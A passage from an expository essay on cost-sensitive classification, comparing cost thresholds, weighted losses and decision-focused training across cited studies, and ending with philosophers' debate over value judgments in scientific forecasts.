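| (−2, 1) | 45% | 12% | Do not act | Do not act |
| (−1, 3) | 5% | 42% | Act | Do not act |
| (1, 3) | 45% | 58% | Act | Act |
| (2, 1) | 5% | 88% | Act | Act |

Acting whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive would be right in all four groups. Minimising the weighted log loss instead gives 0.68x₁ + 0.20x₂, because the two large groups dominate the fit, and the total cost is about 6 per cent higher than necessary. Training with the costs may therefore fail to find a good linear boundary even when one exists.

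### Small and large models on real data

Finocchiaro and colleagues also compared the losses on their own example and on three public data sets about German loan applicants, students at risk of dropping out, and diabetes. They used linear models and four-layer neural networks. The table gives the average cost per case.

| Data | Model | Log loss, then a search for the cut-off | Weighted log loss | Piecewise linear loss |
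|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | Linear | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| | Network | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| German loans | Linear | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| | Network | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Students | Linear | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| | Network | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
| Diabetes | Linear | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| | Network | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

On the first three data sets, the piecewise linear loss has a smaller advantage over log loss in the network than in the linear model. On the loan data, the advantage shrinks from 0.054 to 0.006, which is within the margin of error. We would expect this if the piecewise linear loss helps because the linear model is not flexible enough.

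The diabetes data are an exception, because the piecewise linear loss did worst with a linear model and best with a network. However, the network trained with log loss had a higher cost than the linear model even on the training data (0.752 against 0.668). Its training probably went wrong, so the large gap isn't good evidence about the loss.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to deciding with costs. Finocchiaro and colleagues tried random class weights and kept whichever did best on validation data, instead of applying the threshold that the cost matrix implies. With only 500 cases, this search made the student results worse than no search (0.841 against 0.785). In the constructed example, where a miss costs 5 and a false alarm 1, the ideal line costs 0.300 and the best vertical line about 0.36. The linear model with a searched cut-off cost 0.391, so roughly a third of its disadvantage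 came from the fitting and the search rather than the shape of the boundary.

### Maximising utility directly

Econometricians had reached a similar position earlier. Elliott and Lieli propose choosing the model's parameters θ to maximise

(1/n) Σ b(xᵢ) · [yᵢ + 1 − 2c(xᵢ)] · sign h(xᵢ, θ)

Here h is the model's score, and we act when it is positive. The outcome yᵢ is 1 or −1, c is the cost threshold, and b is the stake, which is the sum of the costs of the two kinds of error in that case. Both c and b can vary from case to case. The bracket equals 2(1 − c) when the event occurs and −2c when it doesn't, so maximising the sum minimises the total cost of the decisions on the training data. With equal costs and a linear score, the method reduces to Manski's *maximum score estimator*.

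The sum is hard to maximise because a small change in θ usually changes no decision, which leaves an algorithm no slope to follow. Elliott and Lieli use simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

In the first of two simulated tests of the method, a single feature x ranges from −2.5 to 2.5 and the log-odds of the event are −0.5x + 0.2x³. The probability crosses one half at −1.58, 0 and 1.58, so a user with a threshold of one half should act between −1.58 and 0 and above 1.58. A straight-line model can cross one half only once. With unlimited data, logistic regression would put the crossing at 0, which earns about 34 per cent of what a user who knew the true probability would earn. A crossing at 1.58 would earn 67 per cent. The two errors cost the same here, so the improvement comes entirely from fitting the model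 to make good decisions.

In the second problem, no polynomial logistic regression can represent p exactly, but a cubic score can reproduce the boundary. The table shows how much of the available utility each method achieved on new cases after training on 75 cases in the first problem and 500 in the second.

| Problem | Logistic, straight line | Logistic, cubic | Maximum utility, straight line | Maximum utility, cubic |
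|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, threshold of one half | 37% | 73% | 50% | 67% |
| First, threshold that rises with x | 12% | 67% | 32% | 61% |
| Second, equal stakes | 60% | 60% | 71% | 81% |
| Second, triple stakes in the middle | 30% | 34% | 57% | 72% |

The cubic logistic regression in the first problem has exactly the right form, and it performs best there. In every other comparison the maximum-utility method does better, often by a wide margin. An engineer may not know which situation applies, because a standard statistical test detected the straight line's error in only about a third of the samples.

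The method also overfits badly. In the first row, the cubic version seemed to achieve 226 per cent of the available utility on its training cases, more than twice what someone who knew p would have achieved on them, but it achieved only 67 per cent on new ones. Logistic regression fell from 139 to 73 per cent. To aim at the boundary, the method counts only whether each decision was right, which discards most of the information in a small sample.

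### When estimating first wins

Operations researchers study the same choice for decisions about quantities, routes and investments, under names such as *decision-focused learning*. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure a forecast by the true cost of the decision it leads to, minus the cost of the best decision. In a simple special case, this measure becomes the share of wrong classifications, and the easier substitute they train with becomes the hinge loss. In their experiments on finding shortest routes through a network, the benefit of training this way generally grew as the model's form became more wrong.

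*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves when estimating first works better and when integrated training does. Estimating first means fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then choosing the best decision under it. Integrated training means choosing the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data. If the model's form is right and there is enough data, estimating first is better, in that its extra cost over the best possible decision is no more likely than that of integrated training to exceed any given amount. If the form is wrong, the extra cost of either approach may stay above zero however much data there is, and that of integrated training settles at the same level or a lower one.

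The newspaper seller's problem shows why. With costs of 4 and 1, the best order is the 80 per cent quantile of demand. Suppose the seller assumes that demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 copies and an unknown mean. If the seller estimates the mean first, the order is the average of past demand plus 8.4 copies. Integrated training instead chooses the mean that gives the order with the lowest total cost on past demand, and that order is the 80 per cent quantile of those past figures.

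If the assumption is right, both orders approach the ideal order as data accumulates, but a sample quantile is noisier than a sample average. Its variance here is about twice as large, so the extra cost is too. After 50 days of data, the order from estimating first costs about 0.14 units a day more than the ideal order, and the order from integrated training costs about 0.29 more.

If the true standard deviation is 20, adding 8.4 copies is far too few. Estimating first then costs 30.8 a day, compared with 28.0 for the best order, and more data won't close the gap. Integrated training raises the estimated mean above the true mean until the order is right.

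If the true standard deviation is 11, the assumption is only slightly wrong and costs the seller about 0.05 a day. Estimating first is then cheaper until the seller has about 160 days of data. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), also finds that estimating first can do better when a model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes the choice as a balance between bias and variance.

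The 2023 theorem applies only to decisions that change smoothly with the parameters, which excludes yes-or-no decisions. But Elliott and Lieli's simulations support the same conclusion, as does a 2022 proof by Hu and co-authors for problems with linear costs. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) takes that proof to suggest that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified.

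### Decisions that combine several uncertain quantities

Perfect forecasts of the wrong quantities can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a delivery company wants to minimise travel time multiplied by the number of parcels. Half the days are rainy, and customers order 30 parcels on rainy days and 10 on dry days. Trips from a depot in the city centre take 40 minutes on rainy days and 20 minutes on dry days. Trips from a depot by the motorway always take 33 minutes.

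Separate forecasts give the city depot an average of 30 minutes and 20 parcels, or 600 parcel-minutes, compared with 660 for the motorway. The true average for the city is 700, because the slow days are also the busy ones. The company would wrongly choose the city depot even though both of its forecasts were right on average.

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) proves that the loss from this mistake, relative to integrated training, can grow without limit as the number of such products in a decision increases. In its example, at least one of the two quantities in each product is always zero, so the product is zero, but both averages are positive. Multiplying separate forecasts therefore gives free options a positive cost, and the decision-maker pays to avoid every one of them. Separate forecasts lead to the best decision if the quantities are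 independent given the features, or if the decision only adds them up.

Cameron and colleagues also simulated the depot problem with 20 customers and 20 possible sites. The gap was zero without correlation and grew as the correlation became more positive. Negative correlation also distorted the estimates but had little effect on the gap, because the company still tended to pick the right site.

Forecasting the product directly did as well as integrated training in these simulations, so the problem was forecasting two separate averages. A company can avoid this problem by forecasting the product or the joint distribution of time and demand, without putting costs into training.

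### Richer models and other users

The usual response to these examples is to improve the model. In the instrument example, an engineer who adds the ratio x₁ / x₂ as a feature gives logistic regression exactly the right form, and the same model then works for every threshold. In Elliott and Lieli's first problem, adding a cubic term raised the share of the available utility that logistic regression achieved from 37 to 73 per cent. The newspaper seller can estimate the standard deviation as well as the mean.

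This reply has limits, because the engineer has to discover the missing feature and a richer model needs more data. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that when data is limited, a correct model with many parameters can do worse than a small, wrong one. Finocchiaro and colleagues add that a large model can be impractical in some uses, such as on small devices or in advertising auctions that need an answer almost at once. They make the same point about omnipredictors, whose guarantees for many users often assume a very rich class of models.

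The gain also holds for only one cost ratio. The line x₁ = −1.1x₂ is ideal for a user with a threshold of 10 per cent. For a user whose errors both cost 1, it leads to a total cost of about 279 units per 1,000 cases, compared with 159 for the vertical line that ordinary logistic regression finds. Moving the trained model's cut-off doesn't solve this, because it shifts the line without changing its slope.

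The seller has the same problem if the publisher's terms change so that the best order is the median. When the true standard deviation is 20, the model fitted by integrated training puts the median 8.4 copies too high, because training raised the mean to correct the order under the old terms. The model fitted by estimating first has the correct median, although its orders under the old terms were too low.

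## Training with costs in flexible models

A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can represent probabilities that a linear model can't, so including costs in its training should help less. It might still help some, because a flexible model trained on limited data can't be accurate everywhere. Researchers have tested whether it does on business data with fairly small models and on images with large networks.

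### Nine data sets and nine thresholds

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, ran the broadest comparison. They used nine public data sets on fraud, direct marketing, departing customers and credit, each with 7,032 to 590,540 cases and base rates from 0.16 to 27 per cent. Costs differed from case to case. In the fraud data, investigating a payment cost 10 units and missing a fraud cost the amount of the payment.

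They trained logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting, each with three different losses. The first was ordinary log loss, and the second was log loss with each case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong. The third was the expected cost itself, which treats the model's output f as the probability of acting:

event occurs: f · cTP + (1 − f) · cFN

event does not occur: f · cFP + (1 − f) · cTN

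They then tried nine thresholds on every model. These included one half, the base rate, the cost threshold for each case and a single cost threshold based on average costs. They also applied both cost thresholds after isotonic recalibration and searched validation data for three more.

Their main measure is *savings*, the fraction by which the model's decisions reduce cost compared with always acting or never acting, whichever costs less. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that only matches the better fixed policy scores 0. (The paper's formula has the wrong denominator and sign, and would give a perfect model a score of minus infinity.) The table shows average savings over the nine data sets.

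| Model | Training loss | Threshold of one half | Single cost threshold | Threshold for each case | Threshold for each case, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Log loss | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Log loss | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
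| | Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Boosting | Log loss | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The network and the boosted trees did best when the researchers trained them without costs and then applied a threshold for each case. Both saved 0.41, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 at a threshold of one half. Only logistic regression did better when trained with costs, saving 0.38 instead of 0.36. This fits the theory for misspecified models. *Analyzing Cost-Sensitive Surrogate Losses via H-calibration* (2025) also finds that training with costs can work better for small models.

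The weighted network saved 0.40 at a threshold of one half, almost as much as the best method. The difference of 0.01 across nine data sets is too small to favour either approach. For the network, using the costs at all mattered much more than the stage at which they were used.

The weighted network saved more than an unweighted network with a single cost threshold, which saved only 0.35. A second experiment suggests that this was because the network learned something from the individual weights about which cases had the most at stake. When Vanderschueren and colleagues trained the weighted network with average costs instead of the cost of each case, its savings at a threshold of one half also fell to 0.35. A bank that knows the amount of a payment when it makes the decision can instead put that amount directly into the threshold.

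Models trained on expected cost had similar savings at most thresholds. Like the weighted hinge loss, this loss pushes outputs towards the extremes, so few lie between the thresholds. The outputs are therefore poor probabilities, with Brier scores of 0.19 to 0.24, against 0.07 for models trained with log loss. Recalibration lowered the scores to 0.07 or 0.08.

### The price of counting costs twice

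In the same experiment, using the costs both in training and in the threshold reduced the savings. The weighted network's savings fell from 0.40 at a threshold of one half to 0.13 with a cost threshold for each case, so its costs rose from 60 to 87 per cent of those of the cheaper fixed policy. This was about the same as the 88 per cent for the unweighted network at one half, which ignored the costs altogether.

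Applying a cost-based threshold to a network trained with cost weights counts the costs twice. If an investigation costs 10 units, a payment of 100 units is worth investigating when its chance of fraud is above 10 per cent. But when an ideal network trained with weights of 100 and 10 gives an output of 10 per cent, the chance of fraud is only 1.1 per cent. A bank that uses its 10 per cent threshold on this output will spend 10 units to investigate a payment with an average loss of little more than 1.

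The damage was even greater when the threshold was set to the base rate, which is a common remedy for class imbalance. Weighted logistic regression then had savings of −1.33, so its decisions cost 2.3 times as much as those of the cheaper fixed policy. Much of this loss probably came from the fraud data set with a base rate of 0.16 per cent, where the six models trained with costs had average savings of −2.58.

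Recalibration undid most of the damage, lowering the weighted network's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.07 and raising its savings with case thresholds from 0.13 to 0.36. The same network's savings were still higher with a threshold of one half and no recalibration. Boosting lost little from double counting (0.30 against 0.32), so the size of the loss also depends on the model.

### Chest X-rays with a weight of 99

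Autor and colleagues used much larger networks and a much heavier weight. They took 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or with no finding, and trained a 121-layer network to choose among the labels. In one version, they gave each image of one chosen disease 99 times the weight of any other image. In the other, they trained with ordinary log loss, then multiplied the forecast for that disease by 99 and rescaled the forecasts to add up to 1. They ran each version five times.

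They did the same with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On these, they used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gave the extra weight to the class that was hardest to recognise.

The table gives averages over the five runs. *Weighted loss* is the log loss on test images with the weight of 99 applied, so lower is better. *Classification utility* counts each correctly classified image in proportion to its weight, so higher is better.

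| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
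| All labels, balanced | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training with the weights gave a worse weighted loss in every row, even though the training was meant to reduce that loss. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied afterwards beat the best of the five runs with weights in training.

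The effect on decisions was smaller, because two sets of forecasts can differ a lot and still lead to the same classification. Utility rose by 6 per cent for pneumonia and 2 per cent for pneumothorax, and was tied for cardiomegaly and infiltration. The tie for infiltration is to be expected, because infiltration makes up 10.5 per cent of the training images and has a weight of 99. It is therefore the best answer unless another label is more than 99 times as probable, so the two versions could disagree on few images.

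The pneumonia result depends on roughly 55 cases, because the base rate is 0.3 per cent and the test set has about 18,000 images. Each case therefore has a large effect on utility. The five runs show how much the result varies with the randomness of training, but not how much it depends on which patients are in the test set. Autor and colleagues also reported each run at its best point on the test data, which overstates the performance of both versions. This can't explain the difference in weighted loss for pneumonia, since the version with weights applied afterwards did better after every pass through the training data.

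In earlier work, three of the four researchers trained networks only to tell pneumonia from no pneumonia. The effects were statistically significant but small, so the case against weights is weaker for a yes-or-no decision than for a choice among many labels. Apart from the balancing weights, Autor and colleagues tried only one cost ratio, so their results don't show whether a weight of 5 or 10 would do harm.

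### Why a heavy weight might hinder learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that training does. It finds features that distinguish patients, and it sets the output for each group the model can tell apart. They argue that a weight of 99 leads to the right outputs but reduces the reward for finding those features.

Take a group of patients with a true probability of disease p, and let the weights on sick and healthy patients be w and 1 − w. As before, the weights multiply the odds of disease by their ratio, which gives the model's best output, q. As p changes, the lowest loss that the model can reach changes at a rate of

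−w · ln q + (1 − w) · ln(1 − q)

Splitting a group into patients at higher and lower risk reduces the loss only if this rate differs between them. With a weight of 99, q is 92 per cent for patients with a 10 per cent risk and 98 per cent for those with a 30 per cent risk. Because these outputs are so similar, the rate is similar too, and separating the two groups reduces the loss only slightly.

Suppose the network learns a feature that divides patients with a 20 per cent risk evenly into groups at 10 and 30 per cent. With equal weights, the average loss on these patients falls by 0.0162. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it falls by 0.0017, about a tenth as much. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, so a feature that lowers it only slightly has little influence on the adjustments. According to Autor and colleagues, scaling up both weights by the same factor wouldn't help, because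 the engineer would have to take correspondingly smaller training steps.

But the weight reduces the reward only at some levels of risk. If a feature divides patients with a 1 per cent risk into groups at 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, the loss falls by about 0.0007 with either set of weights. For small differences in risk, the two rewards are equal at the cost threshold, and below it the heavy weight gives a larger reward, up to about twice the size. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is higher at extreme probabilities and that weights might therefore help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

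This weakens the theory as an explanation for yes-or-no decisions. A doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent makes the same decision for patients at 10 and 30 per cent, so a model that can't distinguish them does no direct harm. The lost reward for distinguishing them would matter if the same features also helped to find the patients near the threshold. The lost reward matters more when there are many labels. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights to keep the starting loss the same, so a larger weight on pneumonia meant a smaller one on every other label. The network was then rewarded less for learning what the other diseases look like, which could also make it worse at recognising pneumonia. This explanation would fit the small effects in the yes-or-no case.

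A simpler possible explanation is that unequal weights make the estimates less precise. In statistical theory, equal weights give the most precise estimates when all observations are equally noisy. Here, a few heavily weighted images dominate the training. By the rough measure from survey statistics used earlier, about 64,000 training images with a weight of 99 on 0.3 per cent of them are only as informative as 3,500 images with equal weights.

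Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because, they argue, it implies that the unweighted network should do better even without later adjustment. Its unadjusted forecasts had a worse weighted loss than those of the weighted network. However, this test can't rule out the explanation. The unadjusted forecasts estimate the true probabilities, but inflated forecasts score better on the weighted loss, so the unadjusted ones would score badly however precise they were. Comparing results across different numbers of training images would be more informative, since the noise from a few heavily weighted images should shrink as their number grows.

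Autor and colleagues present the result as a case of misalignment, the AI safety term for systems that behave differently from what people intended. Alignment research usually focuses on stating the human objective correctly. In these experiments the objective was stated correctly, and training on it still gave worse results by that same objective. They conclude that some human objectives don't belong in the training loss even when people can express them exactly. The X-ray results support this as practical advice, but "misaligned" is a strong word for them. Weighted training used the right objective but gave worse results on it, which can happen with any inefficient estimation method.

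### Weights that fade during training

In large networks, class weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

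The networks had not only similar totals but similar answers. On an average test image, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Networks that had the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.)

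The weights fade because a large network can classify every training image correctly. If the log-odds it gives to the right answer are m, the log loss on that image is roughly e^(−m) once m is large. A weight of 256 changes this to

256 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5))

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the log-odds by 5.5. This matters when the log-odds are around 5. But the network can always reduce its loss further by making every correct answer more confident, and when the log-odds reach several hundred, a shift of 5.5 makes almost no difference. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the training examples lie and not on their weights.

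An ideal model would ignore the weights if every cat were labelled "cat" and every dog "dog", so Byrd and Lipton also ran a test in which they gave the wrong label to 5 per cent of the training images. An image of a cat then had a 5 per cent chance of being labelled "dog", and an ideal model with a weight of 256 on dogs would have called every image a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the networks had memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones.

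Some training methods preserve part of the effect of weighting. A penalty on large coefficients does so by keeping the log-odds from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between a network's layers, also preserved some of it, but they could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Unlike weighting, deleting examples from one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, so the two methods are not interchangeable in these networks. Weighting the loss to offset the deletion did not restore the balance.

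Most engineers stop training long before the effect of the weights has disappeared. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, and engineers usually stop after three or four. The effective cost ratio depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty is. An engineer who sets a weight of 99 may get a model that behaves as if the ratio were 20, and the formula for recovering the true probabilities then gives wrong answers.

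The fading of the weights' effect during training probably doesn't explain the X-ray results. Autor and colleagues used batch normalisation, their networks did best within the first ten passes through the training data, and the weights clearly changed the forecasts.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect of weights fades as training continues, based on gradient descent's tendency to produce wide margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a limited number of steps, the weights' effect on new data depends on how they change the margin and how well they make the training data resemble the target population.

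Memorising the training data can also make a network extremely confident, so that it gives most new cases a probability close to 0 or 1. An organisation that lowers its threshold from 50 to 1 per cent to reflect its error costs will then change few decisions. Recalibration can correct this overconfidence.

### Losses for uncertain costs

A third approach trains with a range of plausible costs instead of one exact ratio. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) describe the cost threshold with a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and the curve narrows as the parameters grow. Beta(5, 45) is a suitable choice if doctors put the threshold at about 10 per cent, give or take 4 percentage points.

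The *Beta loss* is the expected cost of the decisions when the threshold follows this distribution. It is one of the mixtures of thresholds that make up all proper scores. The Brier score corresponds to Beta(1, 1), and log loss is the limit as both parameters approach 0. If the model's output is q and the outcome y is 0 or 1, the loss changes with q at a rate proportional to

(q − y) · q^(α − 1) · (1 − q)^(β − 1)

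The last two factors give the height of the Beta curve at q, so training corrects errors strongly where the output is close to a likely threshold and weakly elsewhere. Because the loss is proper, the ideal output is still the true probability, whatever α and β are, so a user can apply a cost threshold to it without counting the costs twice.

*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) describes the experiments, which used six pairs of classes, such as birds and frogs or shirts and pullovers, from two standard image collections. The researchers added noise to the images until accuracy fell below 90 per cent, because a network whose predicted probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1 would make the same decisions at most thresholds. They then trained networks with 63 Beta losses and measured the cost of the networks' decisions under 99 assumptions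 about the threshold.

Training with the Beta loss that matches the assumed costs was rarely the best strategy and often wasn't competitive. The most reliable choice was Beta(25, 25), which ranked among the ten best losses under 53 per cent of the cost assumptions. This loss puts about 95 per cent of its weight on thresholds between 0.36 and 0.64, so it is designed for users for whom both errors are about equally bad. It also led to low costs for many users who consider one error worse than the other, except when the costs were extremely unequal.

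The researchers compared Beta(25, 25) with log loss and two common variants of it. Focal loss gives less weight to cases the model already classifies easily, and label smoothing replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers. The researchers also added three sets of medical images, trained each network 20 times and recalibrated every network with temperature scaling. Beta(25, 25) had the best average rank on accuracy, log loss, squared error and AUROC. Its lead was statistically significant only over training with log loss, and only when measured by accuracy or log loss.

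The table compares it with log loss on three of the six pairs and on the medical images.

| Images | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, Beta(25, 25) | AUROC, log loss | AUROC, Beta(25, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and frogs | 72.2% | 74.7% | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| Ships and cars | 83.1% | 85.2% | 0.913 | 0.929 |
| Deer and planes | 86.4% | 87.7% | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| Pneumonia | 82.8% | 83.2% | 0.927 | 0.922 |
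| Breast images | 85.2% | 82.7% | 0.851 | 0.835 |
| Chest images | 93.2% | 93.9% | 0.562 | 0.512 |

AUROC improved on all six pairs but fell on all three medical data sets. The researchers had chosen Beta(25, 25) on validation data from those six pairs, which had balanced classes and images with added noise. The medical images had no added noise, and their classes were moderately imbalanced, at about 3.5 to 1. The gains may therefore not carry over to the problems where people most want to use costs. Komisarenko leaves tests with much rarer events to future work.

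If the gains hold up, they probably do not come from information about the users' costs, since the losses that contained the most accurate information rarely did best. Beta(25, 25) may help a network learn from noisy images by concentrating on uncertain cases and largely ignoring confident mistakes. It gives an output of 0.3 only 1.5 per cent of the weight it gives an output of 0.5. This explanation would agree with Autor and colleagues' practical advice to train with whichever loss produces the most informative probabilities and apply the costs afterwards.

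## Who sets the costs in an organisation

A cost ratio is a judgement about how bad different mistakes are, and neither method can supply it. If the costs enter through a threshold, whoever acts on the forecast can set them. If they enter through training, they have to be set while the model is being built, often by the engineer. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar division of labour since the 1950s, asking whether scientists can report their findings without judging what a mistake would cost.

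### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner adds that the usual significance levels in statistics, such as 5 per cent, are conventions without a strict theoretical basis. The cut-off of one half in classification is a similar convention.

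Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the chance of contamination is 1 in 1,000. The physician would refuse the batch if the chance were above 1 in 10,000, but the vet would tolerate 1 in 100. If a scientist declares the batch safe, the physician will give the child a vaccine that is too risky, and if the scientist declares it unsafe, the vet will throw away usable vaccine. Adopting the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone else. If the scientist reports the probability, both can decide correctly.

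Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a judgement about the cost of error. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admitted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

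Rudner's objection is weaker than it looks when applied to a statistical forecaster. Accepting a hypothesis requires a standard for how much evidence is enough, but a forecaster has a best estimate even with little evidence. Under a strictly proper score, the forecaster does best by reporting that estimate, whatever the users' costs are. Adding a safety margin leads to worse decisions. If a forecaster raises a reported risk from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent because missing the disease would do great harm, a doctor who treats above 1 per cent will treat patients who should go untreated. The doctor's threshold already accounts for that harm, so the margin counts it twice.

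### Judgements that come before the number

Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to the choices that produce an estimate. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who points out that a probability depends on accepting certain data, background knowledge and a type of model. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, used as an example studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, in which researchers had to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one without.

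The same problem occurs with X-rays. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images clearly show pneumonia and 10 more are doubtful. If a radiologist labels the doubtful ones as pneumonia to be on the safe side, the base rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent and the forecasts rise with it. The labels now reflect the radiologist's judgement about costs, and a doctor who later applies a cost threshold won't see that.

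Choosing between imperfect models also favours some users over others, because the models' ranking can depend on which thresholds the score emphasises. Karaca goes further and argues that the data never single out one model, so modellers must use social values to set the error costs for training. That argument applies to classifiers that output verdicts. An engineer who trains with log loss and passes on the probabilities doesn't have to choose one cost ratio, although log loss gives some thresholds more weight than others. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some of these arguments reach their conclusions too quickly but agrees that using an algorithm in practice inevitably involves value judgements.

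### Coarse categories and hedged reports

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by considering how advisers have to report. They often have to fit their beliefs into a few standard categories, and then they must choose which way to err. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for a probability of 66 to 100 per cent and "about as likely as not" for 33 to 66 per cent, so a scientist whose estimate runs from 60 to 70 per cent has to choose between them.

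Suppose a medical tool reports risks only in steps of 5 per cent, and 1,000 patients each have a risk of 2 per cent. The tool can round each risk to 0 or 5 per cent.

| Doctor's cost ratio | Threshold | Cost if the tool reports 0% | Cost if the tool reports 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1,980 | 980 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 600 | 980 |

If the scale rounds the probability, its designer must favour either the first doctor, by rounding up, or the second, by rounding down. The designer can avoid this choice by displaying 2 per cent. Steele's argument is therefore strongest where a coarse format is unavoidable, as in public warnings, or where the evidence doesn't justify a precise number.

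In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker argues that scientists don't understand the climate well enough to defend a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. Parker is replying to Eric Winsberg, who holds that social values enter climate probabilities through countless past choices about what to model. Parker objects that many of those choices had practical reasons, such as already having the computer code. Reporting probabilities in coarse categories reduces the influence of such choices, since a small change in the models' results usually leaves a finding in the same category. But a small change that moves a finding across a boundary can alter many users' decisions.

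Douglas's main objection to Jeffrey is that a scientist who reports uncertainty must still judge that the estimate of it is accurate enough. Douglas considers this a moral judgement because it depends on what an error would do. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that plutonium is toxic. They can give a range, say what follows under each assumption, or admit that they don't know. Betz's model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which matches the form of a statement to the state of knowledge, from a full probability distribution down to a remark that a process is poorly understood.

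A hedged report can still guide a decision. Suppose a forecaster can say only that a patient's risk is between 0.3 and 3 per cent, and the doctor's costs are 1 and 99. Treating costs at most 0.7 units more than the best decision, and not treating costs at most 2 units more. A doctor who wants to limit the worst mistake will therefore treat. The doctor has chosen both the costs and how cautious to be, as Betz wants.

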